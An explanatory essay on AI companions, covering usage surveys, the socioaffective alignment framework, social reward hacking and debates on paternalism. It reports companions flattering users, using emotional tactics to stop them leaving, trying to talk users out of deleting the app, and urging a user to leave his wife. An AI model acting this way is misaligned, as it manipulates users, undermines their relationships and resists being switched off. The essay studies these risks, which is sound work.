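# Competing goals of AI companions: present versus future self, user autonomy, and substitution for human relationships

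## What AI companions are and how their goals conflict

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell apps for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI. More often, people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which they may have first used for other tasks. The companies that build and run these systems (providers) have to decide how a companion should behave when the things a user wants from it conflict.

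Ruth, an invented user, moved to a new city for work last year and has talked with her companion most evenings since. Tonight she writes that her sister has cancelled a visit for the second time, and that she is done calling her. The companion could soothe her by agreeing that this hurts and that she deserved better, and Ruth would probably go to bed calmer. It could challenge her by recalling that she mentioned her nephew's illness three weeks ago and asking whether the cancellations mean what she thinks. Or it could suggest that she phone Dana, an old friend who knows both sisters.

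Soothing Ruth would help her feel better tonight. Challenging her would serve her longer-term interests, since next year she may regret losing a sister over two cancelled visits. Suggesting that she phone Dana would support her ties to other people, but the call would take the place of the conversation she came for. Ruth has also told the companion that she wants a listener, not an adviser, so both the challenge and the suggestion go against her request. Yet her readiness to give up on her sister may partly result from months of evenings with a companion that always took her side.

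### Companions by design and companions by use

Researchers define the term "AI companion" differently. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reserves it for conversational systems that companies build for lasting emotional relationships. Unlike ordinary assistants, these systems respond with empathy rather than neutrally and have no particular task to finish. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, uses "AI companionship" as an umbrella term for simulated relationships with chatbots of any kind, including personal advice, emotional support and role-play.

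The wider definition fits how people use AI. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) re-analyses a survey of 467 adults in the United States and Britain who talk to AI for social purposes. About three quarters of them named a general-purpose model as their companion, and a fifth named a dedicated app. Many probably didn't set out to find a companion. According to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), emotional support often grows out of practical requests. For example, someone asks for help with a cover letter and ends up talking about the fear of not finding work.

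Defining AI companions by how people use them groups weak and strong bonds under one name. De Freitas reports a study in which Replika users rated how close they felt to various people and things. They placed the companion above close friends and colleagues, and below only a close family member. ChatGPT users who answered similar questions placed the assistant below every human relationship. So a finding about devoted Replika users may not hold for someone who occasionally tells ChatGPT about a bad day, and vice versa.

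### Why people bond with software

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. His secretary had watched him build it, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. A program therefore doesn't need to be intelligent for people to feel close to it. Frequent use isn't enough to create that closeness, since people spend hours a day on their phones without befriending them. Knowledge of the user isn't enough either, since the algorithms that recommend videos use a good deal of information about a person's tastes, and few people feel close to them.

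*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) draws on older research on how people respond to computers and names two conditions. The technology has to give social cues, such as greetings, jokes or a conversational tone. It also has to have apparent agency, meaning that the user takes it to be the source of the messages rather than a channel for another person. A chatbot with a steady personality meets both conditions, whereas a telephone carries social cues but lacks apparent agency.

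These conditions explain why a single exchange can feel social. A relationship takes more, and Kirk and colleagues borrow three marks of one from the social psychology of human relationships:

- Interdependence: what each party does affects how things turn out for the other.
- Irreplaceability: the relationship would lose its character if someone else took the place of one party.
- Continuity: the exchanges form a series in which earlier ones influence later ones.

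Memory and personalisation bring a chatbot closer to all three. If Ruth's companion remembers her nephew's illness, tonight's talk continues an earlier one. If it has adapted to her humour and history over a year, a fresh copy of the software would not feel like the same companion. Interdependence is the hardest to credit, because it is doubtful that anything Ruth does makes the software better or worse off. Kirk and colleagues answer that the user's perception of a relationship is what matters for their behaviour and well-being, whether or not the software feels anything. They expect this perception to strengthen as assistants take on more of a person's tasks. Their argument about memory is plausible but not yet well supported. In a later trial by some of the same researchers, people whose chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations did not find it more likeable or engaging.

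De Freitas explains the strength of the bond by comparing AI companions with pets, celebrities and other people. A pet responds to its owner and does not judge, but it cannot show that it understands why the owner is upset. A celebrity has an inner life but cannot answer. Other people can understand and reassure, but they are sometimes asleep, busy or critical. An AI companion answers, appears to understand, validates, does not seem to judge, and is available at any hour. This comparison describes typical cases and is not a measurement, but it agrees with what Replika users said when De Freitas and others asked how they would feel about losing various things. The users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and expected to mourn only a pet more.

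People can feel drawn to all this without being deceived. One respondent to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, wrote that AI does not care about its users but is "good at making me feel like it does".

### How many people use them

Estimates of how many adults use AI for companionship range from 4 per cent to a third, mostly because researchers ask different questions. The broadest recent British figure comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of 2,028 adults taken before a trial of companion-like chatbots. Of these adults, 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Most had used general-purpose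 AI such as ChatGPT (68 per cent), and 5 per cent had used a system designed for companionship.

Newer British surveys give both higher and lower numbers. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 20 per cent had tried a companion platform such as Replika or Character.AI, though nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice. Among people who used any chatbot at least weekly, 31 per cent used it for personal and emotional support. These figures are probably too high for the country as a whole, because Enock and Margetts recruited through an online panel on which 93 per cent had used a chatbot, compared with 58 per cent in an Ipsos poll for the BBC that they cite. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports a larger survey by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator,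 which interviewed some people face to face. It found that 54 per cent of adults used AI tools and that 12 per cent of those users did so for conversation, or about one adult in fifteen overall.

In the United States, the wording of the question matters just as much. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. The share was 4 per cent when the question was about companionship, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). In May 2026, the Elon University researchers classed 27 per cent of adult internet users as "AI companion users", but they counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, the most common of which was entertainment. Only a fifth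 of this group, or about 5 per cent of adult internet users, had turned to AI for company when lonely, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

Young people use AI companions more than older people do. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a breakdown of the February survey, found that 20 per cent of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2 per cent of those aged 65 and over. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Most of those with an AI companion did not rate the relationship especially highly, and in most countries the most common rating was medium.

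*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* cites company reports that emotional conversations make up about 3 per cent of all interactions with the general assistants ChatGPT and Claude. That is still a great many conversations, because hundreds of millions of people use these assistants every week, and the providers designed and trained them mainly for other uses.

### Training on ratings

How a companion answers Ruth depends largely on its training. A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The provider then trains it to answer people well, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two or more possible replies to a message and mark the one they prefer, or rate a single reply as good or bad. The provider uses many thousands of these judgements to train a second program, the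 reward model, to predict how a person would rate a new reply. The provider then adjusts the chatbot over many rounds so that its replies earn higher predicted ratings.

Suppose a rater sees Ruth's message with the three replies from the start of this section's story: the soothing one, the challenging one and the one about Dana. The rater has a minute or so and knows nothing about Ruth's sister beyond what is on the screen. The soothing reply looks kind, while the challenge may look cold and the mention of Dana may look like a brush-off. A thoughtful rater might still choose either of the last two, so the method does not guarantee flattery. But it includes no record of what happened afterwards. Nobody checks in March whether Ruth and her sister are speaking, so a reply that helps her by then earns nothing extra for it. Ratings from Ruth herself would have the same gap if she gave them straight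 after reading.

In the paper on their trial, Kirk and colleagues write that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, but people then use them for months. One known by-product of this training is sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that the facts do not justify. They also cite experiments from the 1990s, before modern chatbots, in which people preferred computers that flattered them. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 35 per cent of respondents said that their chatbot at times agreed with them too much.

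Chatbots have also become more relationship-seeking, meaning they show more personality and feeling, disclose things about themselves and signal investment in the user. The trial's researchers ran 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same 100 test prompts and had another model, GPT-4.1, score the replies from 1 to 10 for such behaviour. The average score rose by almost one point a year. Training on ratings would help explain the rise, but providers may also make chatbots warmer on purpose because warmer ones sell better.

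### Three conflicts within one person

Ruth's competing goals are all her own, whereas many disputes about what AI should do are between groups with different interests. Kirk and colleagues call a conflict between one person's own goals an intrapersonal dilemma. Their proposal for handling such conflicts, socioaffective alignment, starts from three of them.

**Present self against future self.** A companion may have to choose between giving Ruth what she enjoys now and giving her what will serve her later. Kirk and colleagues connect this choice with an old disagreement about what well-being is. On the hedonic view, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and little pain, so an evening of comfort is good for Ruth in itself. On the eudaimonic view, a life goes well when it has meaning and the person develops in it, so an uncomfortable evening that leaves her better at handling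 a quarrel may be worth more. The disagreement overlaps with the choice between now and later, but they are not the same. A hedonist can want Ruth to bear some discomfort tonight for more pleasure over the next ten years, and someone with the eudaimonic view can think that comfort is what a grieving person needs tonight.

Ruth asked for a listener. A companion that overrides her request treats her as if she does not know what she wants. But a companion that follows her wishes also influences them, because people take advice more readily from those they feel close to, and each evening's replies affect what she will want the next. It is hard to say when a change in her wishes stops being her own doing.

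**AI companionship versus human relationships.** An AI companion can offer Ruth steady support when no friend would answer the phone. It may also make Dana seem like hard work by comparison, since Dana has her own moods and needs and sometimes thinks Ruth is wrong.

Kirk and colleagues tie each conflict to one of three basic psychological needs. The needs come from Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory, which holds that people must satisfy all three to be well. Competence is the experience of mastering something, including the ability to change one's own behaviour and circumstances. Ruth gains competence if she learns to tell her sister that she is hurt without starting a fight. Autonomy is the ability to make choices that are truly one's own. Ruth exercises it if she breaks with her sister after thinking it over, but not if she drifts into the break because her companion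 kept agreeing. Relatedness is the sense of belonging and connection with others. Ruth has it when Dana calls to ask how the week went.

An AI companion's reply can serve one of a user's needs at the expense of another. Suppose Ruth and her sister aren't speaking, and Ruth asks her companion to write her sister a message. A good message may get them speaking again within days, but Ruth won't have practiced finding the words herself. If the companion refuses so that she will learn, it decides for her that learning matters more than reconciling.

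## Socioaffective alignment as a standard for AI companions

Whether the companion should write Ruth's message is a question of alignment, the work of getting an AI system to do what people want or what is good for them. Kirk and colleagues define socioaffective alignment as aligning an AI system with a person's goals while accounting for how the system and the person influence each other socially and emotionally. Judging the companion's reply by this standard requires knowing how a year of such evenings has affected Ruth, as well as reading the transcript of this one.

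Kirk and colleagues focus on a single person and a single AI system. They contrast this with sociotechnical research, which studies how institutions, markets and inequalities influence a technology and how it affects them. They draw an analogy with aviation, where safety depends partly on how organisations work and partly on how much one person can attend to at once.

### Why the target moves

In ordinary alignment, developers specify or demonstrate a person's goals, and the AI system represents them as a reward function, which gives higher scores to outcomes the person wants more. Developers also check whether the system meets those goals and correct it when it does not, and this feedback is called the reward signal. To keep the problem manageable, researchers have usually assumed that the goals are stable, that they exist before the person meets the AI, and that the AI does not affect them.

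A thermostat fits these assumptions well. Someone who wants her living room at 20 degrees wanted that before she bought the thermostat, and she can check the temperature with a thermometer. The thermostat doesn't change which temperature she likes.

A companion can change both the reward function and the reward signal. Suppose that in January Ruth wanted to get on better with her sister. By December, after months of sympathetic agreement from the companion, she mostly wants to avoid her. The reward function has changed because her goal has. She may also have come to hear any disagreement as unkindness, and so rate soothing replies above probing ones even when the probing ones would help her get what she wants. This change in her judgement alters the reward signal. A developer who looked only at December's ratings would see a success, because the companion gives Ruth what she asks for and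 she approves. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a relationship makes alignment a "non-stationary target".

Others had already argued that AI can change people's preferences, often when writing about the systems that recommend videos and posts. Kirk and colleagues add that a relationship is likely to make the effect much stronger, because a user may become attached to the companion, feel indebted to it or want to please it. They base this mainly on research on human relationships, where emotional closeness impairs judgement. It is reasonable to predict the same for chatbots, but they note that researchers have done surprisingly little to test how AI changes what people want.

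### Social reward hacking

In AI safety research, reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The standard example is a cleaning robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans up and learns to knock over vases so it has more to clean up. Kirk and colleagues combine this idea with social engineering, in which a scammer wins someone's trust to get their money or information. They define social reward hacking as an AI's use of social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in a way that earns short-term reward but harms the user's long-term psychological well-being. The reward might be a longer conversation, a more personal disclosure or a better rating.

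Social reward hacking can happen without anyone intending it, since flattery can be a by-product of training on ratings. Kirk and colleagues think it may be most worrying when neither the user nor the system is aiming at it, because people can recognise a scammer and take precautions. Their paper opens with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot after hours of conversation, though he hadn't wanted to, and said it felt like having his mind hacked.

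Their first example is flattery. They cite studies in which it led adults to make biased strategic decisions, and others that link excessive praise to narcissism in children. Both lines of research predate modern chatbots, but later work has tested AI directly and is closer to Ruth's situation. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that sycophantic AI makes people in a conflict feel less responsible for it and less willing to repair the relationship.

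Kirk and colleagues' other main example is a companion that discourages its user from leaving, which they connect with corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify an AI system or shut it down without resistance. Replika chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Even without such pleas, a strong bond can make a companion hard to give up or switch off. Users have reported distress during routine maintenance and grief when a service closed.

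Newer studies suggest that manipulation by AI companions is common but avoidable. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that nearly a quarter of users of three apps said goodbye before leaving, and that several apps responded to such messages with emotional tactics to keep users from going. Flourish, an app designed for well-being, showed no sign of these tactics. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of young adults' romantic experiences with companions, describes products that were quick to start or intensify a romance and that worked to break down the boundaries users had set.

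The word "hacking" fits the robot better than it fits a companion that keeps Ruth talking past midnight. The robot's designers did not get the clean room they wanted, but a provider that profits from long conversations may get exactly what it wants from such a companion. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour can be deliberate as well as accidental, but they use one term for both. The difference affects the remedy, because a provider has much less reason to fix behaviour that makes it money than to fix an accident.

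Applying the definition also requires knowing what serves a person in the long run. A guilt-inducing message at goodbye is easy to classify. The soothing reply Ruth receives is harder, because it counts as social reward hacking only if it leaves her worse off later, and Kirk and colleagues offer no test for that.

### Remedies for the three dilemmas

The remedies that Kirk and colleagues suggest for their three dilemmas vary a good deal in detail.

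**Competence.** When the present and future selves conflict, immediate help such as writing Ruth's message may satisfy the need for competence only shallowly. One remedy is "friction by design", adding small barriers so that people don't lose abilities through disuse. For example, the companion might ask Ruth for her own first sentence before it offers a draft. Another remedy is rational persuasion, in which the companion gives relevant information and sound arguments, such as evidence-based health advice.

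Kirk and colleagues add the condition that the user should want to be persuaded. This avoids most of the charge of paternalism, which is interfering with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good. But it also rules out persuasion where the conflict is sharpest. Ruth has asked for a listener, so a companion that may challenge only willing users cannot challenge her. Kirk and colleagues attach no such condition to friction, which gets in the way of everyone who encounters it, including people who never asked for self-improvement. A provider that adopted both persuasion and friction would therefore need to decide when a user's consent is necessary.

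**Autonomy.** A companion could help people make choices that are their own. Other scholars have proposed AI systems that act as "attention guardians" or "choice engines", which help people find what they care about amid too much information. But the same system could make the choices for them. Kirk and colleagues admit that it is difficult to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence. Few people would object if Ruth took up running because her companion suggested it and was glad a year later. Her being glad would be less reassuring if the companion had suggested that she stop seeing Dana.

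To address this problem, they propose oversight tools that would flag troubling patterns early and help users notice dynamics they would not endorse on reflection. They leave the formal question of how to identify an AI's influence on a person to other research. Such a tool might show Ruth that her companion had taken her side in 19 of their last 20 conversations about her sister, and let her decide what to make of it. This would respect her judgement more than a barrier would. But someone would have to choose which patterns count as troubling, and software would have to analyse very private conversations to find them.

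**Relatedness.** Kirk and colleagues accept that companions can ease loneliness and may partly meet the need to belong. But they think companions could also damage human relationships directly, by telling a man to leave his wife, as some chatbots have done. The damage could also be indirect, if people grow so used to a companion that never argues that they become worse at compromise. People who are lonely or have poor relationships often become more attached to AI, so they could rely on it more and more as their human ties weaken. Kirk and colleagues suggest no remedy specific to this dilemma, although friction and oversight tools might help.

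### An earlier standard based on four values

A year earlier, *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google and two British universities, had proposed a different standard for judging when a relationship between a user and an AI assistant is appropriate. Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind worked on both papers, which share many concerns. But Kirk and colleagues start from psychological needs, while Manzini and colleagues start from what makes relationships between people morally acceptable. They draw four values from medical ethics, virtue ethics and the ethics of care, and match each value to a risk.

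| Value | What it asks of a relationship | Risk with an AI assistant | Advice to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Its burdens should not consistently outweigh the good it does | Disturbing replies and bad advice | Test for both before release, and study their effects on users |
| Flourishing | It should leave people room to become who they want to be | Constant agreement, which discourages self-criticism and makes other people seem difficult | Work out how far to personalise, whether to limit use, and whether to serve present wants or longer-term interests |
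| Autonomy | People should act on their own motives, with enough information and free from control | Manipulation of users who have become emotionally dependent | Do not design for dependence, test for it, and give users a real say |
| Care | The stronger party should attend to the needs of the weaker | Withdrawal of a service that someone has come to rely on | Commit to users' needs and limit the harm if the service ends |

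Manzini and colleagues intend these values as a minimum. They call a relationship appropriate if it is not inappropriate, and beyond that they leave each person to decide what relationship, if any, to have with an AI. They accept that benefit and flourishing may both amount to well-being, but they separate the two because thinking about benefit draws attention to particular short-term effects, and thinking about flourishing to a whole life over a longer period. Their framework therefore included both present and future selves before Kirk and colleagues presented them as a dilemma.

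Manzini and colleagues also explain why developers tend to favour the present self. Developers can collect millions of clicks and ratings that show what people choose, but finding out what people would prefer with all the relevant information and time to think is much harder. Products that satisfy immediate wants are also easier to sell. Manzini and colleagues want people to have the option of an assistant that helps them improve, but they do not conclude that an assistant should do this. They leave open whether it should follow a user's apparent preferences or some idea of the user's longer-term interests.

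The three psychological needs of competence, autonomy and relatedness describe the user's condition, while the value of care also covers what the developer owes the user. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who turns down a programme that would help with getting around a city, because an AI assistant already does the job. The developer then discontinues the assistant. The three needs could describe what this person has lost. Under the value of care, the developer, which let the person depend on its product, also owed them something.

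Manzini and colleagues acknowledge problems with basing the values on human relationships. An assistant can simulate care but, if it has no feelings, cannot be concerned for anyone. Some people may also choose an AI for something human relationships do not offer, and it is then unclear why those relationships should set the standard. The values also come from Western traditions, and people elsewhere might choose different ones.

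In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), three of the same researchers and a colleague apply the four values to AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks such as buying a gift or switching a phone contract. They ask that users keep meaningful control over how deep and intense their relationship with an agent becomes, and that developers be clear about how long a system will last and let users take their data elsewhere. They also want agents to complement human relationships, not replace them.

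This last requirement goes further than the 2024 paper, which left people free to decide what place an AI should have in their lives. It works well for Ruth, who has Dana and a sister, but less well for someone with nobody to call. *Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI* (Shi, 2026) examines the case of AI companionship for older adults and identifies several tensions, including that the AI may become a person's only accessible option and that people disagree over whose values should guide the system. A widower who cannot leave his flat might think an AI friend is much better than none, and a rule against replacing human relationships does not show that he is wrong.

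### How much next year should count

Published criticism that names socioaffective alignment is hard to find, and works that cite it mostly approve of it. The main objections to its structure come from research on related problems or follow from the framework's own terms.

One gap is in the treatment of time. Kirk and colleagues ask how to discount long-term well-being against present well-being, and they leave the question open. The answer can decide what a companion should do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soothing Ruth is worth 3 units of well-being tonight and nothing later. Challenging her costs 1 unit tonight and brings 6 units next year if she makes up with her sister. Let *d* be the weight of next year's well-being relative to tonight's, and *p* the chance that the challenge works. Challenging her is better when

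6 × *d* × *p* − 1 > 3,

which means that *d* × *p* must be greater than two thirds. If the challenge is certain to work, a companion that counts next year at three quarters of tonight should challenge her, and one that counts it at half should soothe her. If next year counts in full but the challenge has only a 60 per cent chance of working, the companion should soothe her again. Two people could accept everything in the framework and still disagree about the reply, either because they value the future differently or because they make different guesses about Ruth's sister.

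The framework does not rank the three needs either. People require all of them, which counts against a companion that comforts Ruth by destroying her ability to act for herself. But this gives little help with smaller trade-offs, such as accepting slightly less practice at hard conversations in exchange for a quicker reconciliation.

Denton and colleagues want AI training to take account of effects over months and years. They say a standard for this would have to specify whose welfare it promotes, over what period, according to which values, and with what distribution of benefits and harms. Kirk and colleagues specify the user's welfare and three needs, but not the period or the weight given to each need.

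There are good reasons to leave these open. People and cultures differ in how much discomfort they will accept for later gains. Denton and colleagues themselves warn against replacing immediate preferences with one fixed idea of long-term welfare. A researcher evaluating a companion may find a list of needs to check more useful than a formula with false precision.

A provider is in a different position because it has to choose what to train the companion on. A typical reward model gives each reply a single score, so a provider that trains on several goals must weight them, even if no one discusses the weights. According to Denton and colleagues, recommender platforms that had optimised for clicks moved on to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether users stayed and kept using the product. A companion provider could make the same mistake and report that it serves people's long-term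 interests because they keep coming back, even though people also keep coming back when they find it too painful to leave.

### Whether people can tell that their needs are met

The framework also needs a way to measure competence, autonomy and relatedness. Researchers usually rely on self-reports, and those about AI are often encouraging. For example, *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that language models supported all three needs, but also that the AI gave people a sense of exploring freely while limiting the conditions under which they explored. A questionnaire about whether people feel free will measure that feeling but may miss the limits.

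For *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China, recruited mainly through online communities of AI companion users. They measured competence by asking how strongly people agreed with statements such as "I can interact with my AI companion with ease and competence". This is narrower than what Kirk and colleagues mean by competence, since Ruth could agree strongly with that statement and still have no idea how to talk to her sister.

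Liu and colleagues modelled autonomy, relatedness and competence as separate needs, but the correlations between them in the survey ranged from 0.976 to 0.995, where 1 would mean that they were statistically indistinguishable. This may be a weakness of the questionnaire, which had only two questions for each need. It is still a serious problem for anyone using such a survey to test whether a companion improves relatedness while reducing autonomy.

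Greater satisfaction also went with greater dependence. Liu and colleagues measured problematic dependence with six statements, on topics such as failed attempts to cut down, irritability without the companion and putting it before real people. Among users who found their companions equally human-like, those whose need satisfaction was one standard deviation higher scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on dependence. The survey measured both at a single point in time, so it cannot show that satisfaction leads to dependence. Some of the link may also come from overlapping questions. One of the dependence statements is that the companion "really understands me as a person", and a contented user who could easily stop might well agree. Still, a provider could not treat a high satisfaction score as evidence that its users were doing well.

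Satisfaction with a companion also doesn't always reflect how well someone's social life is going. *Self-Expansion Through AI* sorted users into five groups, from people who treated the AI largely as a useful object to people with an intimate bond. Satisfaction of the need for relatedness rose steadily from the most detached group to the most attached, but loneliness was only weakly related to group. These results are compatible because the relatedness measure covers whether a particular relationship provides care, closeness and belonging, while loneliness concerns a person's connections in general. Ruth could feel close to her companion and still be lonely. In their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues likewise found that relationship-seeking chatbots temporarily improved people's mood but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health.

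Kirk and colleagues argue that a relationship with an AI changes the user's perceptions, so the user's approval becomes an unreliable guide to whether the AI is doing well. The same problem affects users' reports that their needs are met, since these are also perceptions, though this point doesn't appear in the studies. If Ruth's companion often tells her how well she understands people, she may rate her own competence more highly whether or not it has improved. "Do you feel competent?" is a more important question than "Did you like this reply?", but a companion can influence the answers to both.

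Self-reports are still useful, since nobody can know whether Ruth feels that she belongs without asking her. But researchers also need other evidence, such as how often she sees friends, how she handles the next quarrel, and what the people close to her have noticed. Kirk and colleagues call for studies of real relationships in natural settings, which could collect such evidence, though this would be slow and expensive. Denton and colleagues point out that diaries and repeated surveys are hard to run on a large scale, and that a change in someone's life is hard to trace to one feature of a chatbot when so much else is going on.

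### People and institutions outside the conversation

Describing Ruth's problem as a conflict among her own goals leaves out her sister, who has a sick child and may need help. Under the framework, the sister matters because Ruth needs relatedness. If Dana and the companion could meet that need, the framework would give Ruth no further reason to repair the relationship with her sister. Yet most people would think the sister's own interests matter too. This objection goes beyond what critics have published, but Manzini and colleagues concede a similar point about their own standard, noting that a relationship with an AI may benefit its user and still be inappropriate if the user neglects loved ones who depend on them.

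Some effects appear only across many users. Denton and colleagues suggest that if enough people get used to one-sided, undemanding relationships, norms of give and take could weaken even among people who never use a companion. They present this as a risk, and there is still little evidence for it. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that AI companions exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. Asking whether Ruth's needs are in balance does not address why so many people are lonely or who profits from their loneliness.

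Kirk and colleagues do not claim to cover all this. They present their agenda as a complement to existing research and describe sociotechnical work as the other half of the picture. That is a fair answer to the charge that they ignore society, but a less satisfactory one if the social questions have to be settled before the individual ones make sense. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, cites their framework approvingly for looking beyond single exchanges, but argues that better alignment alone cannot solve the moral problems of AI companionship. Even if Ruth's companion balanced all her needs perfectly, its provider could change its personality overnight, and she could not prevent or reverse the change from within the conversation.

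## The case for leaving the choice to the user

Socioaffective alignment requires someone to judge whether a companion is good for its user. The liberal answer in Ruth's case is that she should be the judge. She is an adult, she knows that she is talking to software, and she has asked for a listener. Her friends can tell her she is making a mistake, but on this view neither a government nor a provider should make the decision for her.

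### Mill's principle and two arguments for it

The best-known defence of this view is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people, and that the adult's own good is never a sufficient reason. He counted both legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion as coercion. He also defended people's freedom to follow tastes that others consider "foolish, perverse, or wrong".

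Mill's principle still allows people to reason with someone, or even plead with them, for their own good. He would therefore not have objected to a companion that told Ruth she was being unfair to her sister, but he would have opposed a law that stopped her from having a companion.

The principle applies less clearly to providers. Like a bookshop that doesn't stock romances, a company that doesn't offer romantic role-play forces nobody to do anything. But after a year with one companion, Ruth cannot easily go elsewhere if it starts cutting her off at eleven every night. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in his entry on paternalism for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2002), notes that some people apply the term only to coercion by the state, while others include institutions and individuals. The nightly cut-off can count as paternalism only in the wider sense, because a company imposes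 it.

Dworkin, in his earlier essay *Paternalism* (1972), finds two arguments in Mill. One, about consequences, is that people usually know their own circumstances better than officials do and care more about how their lives go, so interference tends to go wrong. Ruth knows what her evenings were like before she had a companion, and a rule written for millions of users may fit her badly. But this argument supports only a presumption against interference, because evidence could show that a particular restriction does more good than harm. Dworkin also quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's complaint that Mill gave everyone the psychology of a middle-aged man with fairly fixed desires, which poorly describes someone whose companion may be changing what she wants.

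The other argument is about autonomy. Choosing how to live is part of being in charge of one's own life, and it has value even when the choice is unwise. A provider that overrode Ruth for her own good would deny her that control, even if she slept better afterwards. This argument does not depend on outcomes, so it is harder to refute with evidence. Yet Dworkin points out that it permits some paternalism. Mill himself would not have enforced a contract to sell oneself into slavery, because it would end the person's freedom to make later choices. Respect for autonomy can therefore justify limits that protect a person's ability to keep choosing.

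### Soft and hard paternalism, means and ends

In the encyclopedia entry, Dworkin divides paternalism up in several ways, and two of the distinctions are especially useful for companions.

**Soft and hard paternalism** differ over whether to stop people who know what they are doing. Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him if there were no other way to find out whether he knew of the danger, and would let him go on if he did. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. Suppose a man spends most of his wages on gifts for his companion because he thinks that an employee of the company writes its messages. A provider that holds his payments until he understands that he is talking to software is a soft paternalist. A provider that refuses his money for his own good, even though he understands this and still wants to pay, is a hard paternalist.

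Dworkin distinguishes "weak" paternalism, which allows interference only with the means people choose to reach their ends, from "strong" paternalism, which also allows interference with the ends themselves. Suppose Ruth wants to be fresh for work but keeps talking to her companion app past midnight. If the app closed at eleven without asking her, it would interfere with her means, since her late nights defeat her own aim. If she had thought about it and preferred the conversations to the sleep, the same closing time would override her ends. If she had set the closing time herself, it would not be paternalism, because Dworkin applies the word only where the person has not consented.

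A person's ends can be hard to identify. Ruth says that she is done with her sister, but she may also care a good deal about family and loyalty. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* separates judgements that are mistaken by the person's own standards, including those of her "true" or "ideal" self, from judgements that are mistaken only by someone else's standards. A provider that steers Ruth back to her sister could claim to be serving her true self. Dworkin is wary of this reasoning when people use it to deny that they are interfering. The provider might be right about Ruth, but it would still be overruling what she said.

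### What users say they gain

The case for letting users choose is stronger because many report benefiting from a companion. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. The researchers sorted the students' answers to open questions and found that 63.3 per cent described at least one benefit. About half valued Replika as a friend that was always available or did not judge them, 18 per cent described something like therapy, and 24 per cent reported changes in their lives, such as handling stress better in a relationship. Thirty students said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

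The survey cannot show how often companions help, because it had no comparison group and excluded people who had quit the app within a month. Maples and colleagues themselves warn of selection bias. They collected the data in late 2021, when Replika included replies scripted by clinical psychologists and referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines, so the results may not apply to other companions. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a later review, discusses the thirty students alongside a test in which none of 29 commercially available chatbots responded adequately to a crisis. Another review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, describes a randomised trial lasting several weeks in which some people got short-term relief, but heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with more reliance and loneliness.

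Not everyone who reports benefits is isolated. On a standard scale, 90 per cent of the Replika students counted as lonely, but 90 per cent also felt that they had medium or high support from other people. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in close relationships with general-purpose chatbots, at least five of whom had a human partner. One turned to the companion when lonely because their husband was away. Another had a wife who liked how happy the companion made her spouse. A third, whose husband at one point asked for the AI relationship to stop, explained to him that it was a different kind of love and took nothing away from him.

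Among the same 13 people, five valued a place free of judgement, three said the companion had helped them work through trauma, and two said they were less lonely. Eight volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD, and many of them gave this as a key reason the relationship suited them. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. The benefit users reported most was reduced loneliness, and few reported harm, though some acknowledged emotional dependence. But members of such a community are likely to vote for happy stories, and the researchers classified the posts with a language model that agreed only moderately with a second model given the same task.

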